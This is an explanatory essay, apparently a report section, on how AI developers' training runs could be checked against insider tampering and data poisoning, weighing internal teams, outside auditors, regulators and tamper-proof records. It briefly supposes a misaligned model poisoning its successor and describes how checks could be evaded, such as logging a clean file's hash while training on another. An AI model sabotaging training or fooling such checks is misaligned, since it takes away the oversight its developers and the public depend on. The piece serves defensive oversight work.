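Like a full second run, these methods would not catch a poisoned document that the trainer had declared. Methods that hide the data also prevent the verifier from screening the documents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also prove claims about the content of its data, such as that it had applied a particular filter. That would show that the filter had run, but the filter could still miss a poisoned document that looked harmless.

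A training transcript can help after someone discovers poisoned data. A Training Witnesses certificate, for example, contains hashes of short stretches of the training data, so anyone with a copy of a malicious document can find out whether the model trained on it.

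## Who could check an AI developer's training runs

Any volunteer with a spare computer can rebuild a Debian package, because the source is public and most builds take minutes. Volunteers don't need Debian's approval, and Debian can't dismiss them for reporting a mismatch.

A leading AI developer keeps its data, code and settings secret, and repeating even a run the size of DeepSeek's would cost about $17 million. Almost everyone with the chips and skill to do it is a competitor, an investor or a supplier. A competitor's engineers would willingly report a mismatch, but a developer would be least willing to show them its methods. Anyone can download Open-1B's data and repeat a training step at home, so these obstacles come from the industry rather than from training itself.

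Cost may be the easiest obstacle to overcome. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They intend the money for work such as testing models and safeguards, but one company's share, $200 million a year, would pay for almost twelve repetitions of a DeepSeek-sized run, or one repetition of a run ten times as large.

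Access is a harder problem because outsiders can see secret data and checkpoints only if someone at the company agrees, and that person can usually withdraw permission later.

### A separate team inside the company

A developer could have its own staff check its training runs, much as SolarWinds now builds its products in separate environments that no single person can fully access. The team would need the declared training recipe, the data, the checkpoints, and machines that the training staff cannot administer. This material would be easier to keep secret than in an outside check because none of it has to leave the company. Repeating a random one per cent of DeepSeek's run would cost about $170,000 in computing, plus salaries and the expense of any slowdown from making the training exactly repeatable.

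A checking team separate from the training team would have a fair chance of catching a researcher who used an altered library throughout a run. It would do little against a researcher who got poisoned examples into the approved data, or an administrator with access to both teams' machines. If the same AI model does much of the work for both teams, they may not be independent in practice.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing work on data filters among several teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole process. They warn that this reduces productivity, may make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who still understand all of it.

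If a checking team never finds anything, the company may be honest or the team may be missing every attack. Managers can find out which by staging an attack, such as having someone swap a checkpoint during a practice run. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for data filters, planting known malicious samples to see whether the filters catch them.

### An outside auditor

Outside auditors do not depend on the developer's managers for promotion. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have office space, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

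Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside the company. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, but a misaligned model in internal use could try to poison its successor long before that testing. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the conclusion.

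Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that such evaluators should help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Gyges (2026) quotes this commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No." Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that they have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants.

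METR's first publications under closer access partly answer the first objection. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators too close to Anthropic would probably not have published that concern.

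The other two objections are harder to answer. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in certain categories and decides what belongs in them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, but readers could not judge the redacted evidence themselves.

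Redaction should be a smaller problem for a check on training than it was for METR, which was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The evidence for that could help competitors. An auditor who repeats parts of a training run can report how many segments matched without revealing how the model works. The auditor could also announce a mismatch without giving away secret details, though explaining it might require them.

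To check a training run, an auditor would need the data, the committed checkpoints, computing time, and the right to choose which segments to repeat, as well as documents and interviews with staff. An insider could still show the auditor a clean run and deploy different weights, so the auditor would also have to compare the final checkpoint with the weights on the company's servers.

### A government body

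Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot make them leave. A government body with similar powers could demand the complete record of a training run, and an executive would find it much harder to end the inspection.

Such a body would need to see everything a private auditor sees. It would also need its own computers or the right to use the developer's, and it would have to hire specialists, whom AI companies can usually pay more. Taxpayers or a levy on developers would have to cover the cost.

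Banerjee and Aarne recommend a more modest role for the US government. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, and private security companies would try to poison their models. These exercises could reveal weaknesses, but they would not show whether anyone had tampered with a particular run.

A government that checks training runs could also be the attacker. An employee it had recruited would be the insider best placed to get past its examiners, and foreign customers might suspect this even if it had not happened. Government offices are also not especially safe places to keep a developer's secrets, since the SolarWinds attackers targeted nine US federal agencies.

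### Records that staff cannot alter

A developer could also store its training records on hardware that lets staff add entries but not change or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such storage for training data, including write-once drives. The records would need to include hashes of the code, data and checkpoints, along with the settings and the names of the people who changed them. Outsiders could hold copies of the hashes without learning the developer's methods.

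Banerjee and Aarne say that a complete audit trail would require a snapshot of the weights at every training step, and expect this to create major storage problems. For Open-1B, at two bytes per weight, copies from all 80,957 steps would take up about 260 terabytes, while the SHA-256 hashes of those copies would fit in 2.6 megabytes. For a model a thousand times larger, the copies would take up 260 petabytes, but the hashes would still fit in 2.6 megabytes.

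A developer could keep a hash of the model's weights from every training step and a full copy of the weights from perhaps one step in a thousand. Nobody can reconstruct weights from a hash, so to check the steps in between, someone would have to repeat the training from the previous full copy and get exactly the same weights.

The hardware preserves whatever it receives, so an engineer who controls the software that feeds it could record the hash of a clean data file while training the model on a different file. The records also help only if someone reads them in time. The LiteLLM attacker overrode a protection on the release repository at least half an hour before the malicious release, and nobody reacted.

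### When the insider is an executive

All these arrangements are weaker against the people who run the company. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. An executive might also choose the checking team's manager, negotiate the auditor's contract, or approve an exception to the record-keeping rules. Requiring two people to approve a change does little if one executive can pressure both, much as one thief controlled both accounts at LiteLLM.

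Executives rarely work on training themselves, so they would have to involve someone who does, and that person might refuse or report them. An executive who could give the task to an AI agent, however, might not need a human accomplice. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior researchers have direct access to data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

Employees do not always speak up, either. Banerjee and Aarne cite Volkswagen, Theranos and Enron as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability. Volkswagen is the closest precedent for a backdoored model, because its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. People inside the company built the software, and outside researchers helped expose it by measuring emissions on the road.

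Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, partly addresses this problem. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to stop insiders from using models to cause catastrophic harm, including by modifying them without authorisation. These safeguards would apply to staff "up to and including the company's CEO". However, the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

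Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment in a risk report is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the board's members. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks.

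Some other rules in the policy would make it harder for an executive to hide something. At least 200 employees see each unredacted report, the trust must approve outside reviewers, and a board member receives complaints about the responsible officer. Anyone checking training runs would need similar protection. The safest arrangement would probably be for the board or the trust to appoint and pay the checker, under a contract the chief executive could not end.

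### What developers have promised

Many measures against theft also make tampering harder, but some do not. For example, a rule that stops employees from copying model weights out of the building does not prevent poisoned data from entering the training set.

Anthropic's earlier plans focused on theft. In October 2024, it planned to require a second employee's approval for access to model weights, and gave theft as the reason. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard was meant to stop. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) addresses tampering directly. It aims to keep central records of all critical development work, partly to ensure that training "hasn't been manipulated by insiders or attackers (or AI models themselves)".

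| Anthropic's measure | Main protection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second employee's approval for access to weights | Against theft | Part of the 2024 plans |
| Provenance records for software packages | Against tampered code | Part of the 2024 plans |
| Central records of critical development work | Against theft and tampering | Due by 1 January 2027 |
| Checks on a sample of post-training data | Against training that conflicts with Anthropic's published principles for its models | No longer routine |
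| Inference verification | Against changes to the weights after training | Prototype |

The central records would be the most useful for checking a training run. Anthropic plans to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems, so the searching model's independence is important. The public version of the goal does not mention repeating any training or letting outsiders verify the records. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the roadmap's contents as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

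Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company stopped its routine checks on samples of post-training data because they had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. That is a good reason to drop a check for ordinary mistakes, but a weaker one for dropping a check against tampering, because attacks are rare and even an excellent check will usually find nothing. Stopping these checks probably removed little protection against tampering, since they were meant to find serious conflicts that Anthropic's own model, Claude, could recognise, and would probably have missed a well-hidden backdoor.

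Inference verification checks that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that an attacker had replaced the weights on Anthropic's servers, but it would not detect a backdoor planted during training, because the answers would still come from the expected weights.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Access to a trained model helps outsiders find out what it does, but is not enough to check how the company trained it.

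### Laws and standards

The companies' own policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). If those policies contain little about training integrity, the laws may well have the same gap.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. This requirement covers an employee who swaps a checkpoint, but it is less clear whether it covers one who poisons the training data, because the weights then change through training the company authorised. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes insiders among the threats that developers should guard against.

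Requiring developers to describe their security is much weaker than requiring them to let someone check it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than California and New York law by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. This implies that a developer can comply with both states' laws without an independent evaluator. Anthropic also wants developers to protect all the systems they use to build models from both outsiders and their own staff.

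Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The pledge will achieve little until someone decides what the auditors may see. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund evaluators. It plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December 2026.

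US standards for protecting AI models against tampering are less developed than those for preventing theft. The research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights against thieves of increasing ability. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering, and urge NIST to create voluntary guidance covering the whole development process. Prosecuting an insider might also be difficult. Banerjee and Aarne believe nobody has yet tested whether the main US computer crime law applies to employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

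### The case against outside checking

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before letting outsiders check their training runs, the most serious being the risk of leaks. If the developer and an auditor each had a 2 per cent chance a year of a break-in that exposed any training data they held, giving the auditor a full copy would nearly double the yearly chance of a leak, to about 4 per cent.

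The auditor could avoid this by working in the developer's offices on the developer's equipment, as METR's staff do, but would then depend on machines run by the company being audited. As a compromise, the auditor could own a set of sealed computers inside the developer's building, with no internet connection, and take away only a list of matches and mismatches. Zero-knowledge proofs would resolve the conflict more completely if they required less computation.

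Delay is a weaker objection, at least to checks on samples. Repeating one per cent of DeepSeek's run would take about 67,000 chip-hours, so an auditor with 1,000 chips could finish in under three days if the segments could run at the same time. Repeating the whole run on as many chips as the original used would take another four weeks, which a company racing its competitors would be much less willing to accept. Stricter security inside the company could slow its work more than the audit would. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one to two years, though by October it was planning to run finished models in isolated environments soon.

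An outside checker also gives attackers another target. The compromised security scanner that led to the first LiteLLM attack was dangerous because it ran inside the build pipeline. An auditor who receives copies of the data and checkpoints, but has no access to the training machines, cannot be used to alter the model. A corrupt auditor could still steal the copies or approve a tampered run. The company should therefore keep its own checks, so that an attacker would have to defeat both those and the auditor's.

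Customers could instead protect themselves without checking anyone's training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. This is cheaper, needs no access to secrets, and limits the damage if an insider corrupts one company's model. It would help less if several developers had trained on the same poisoned public data.
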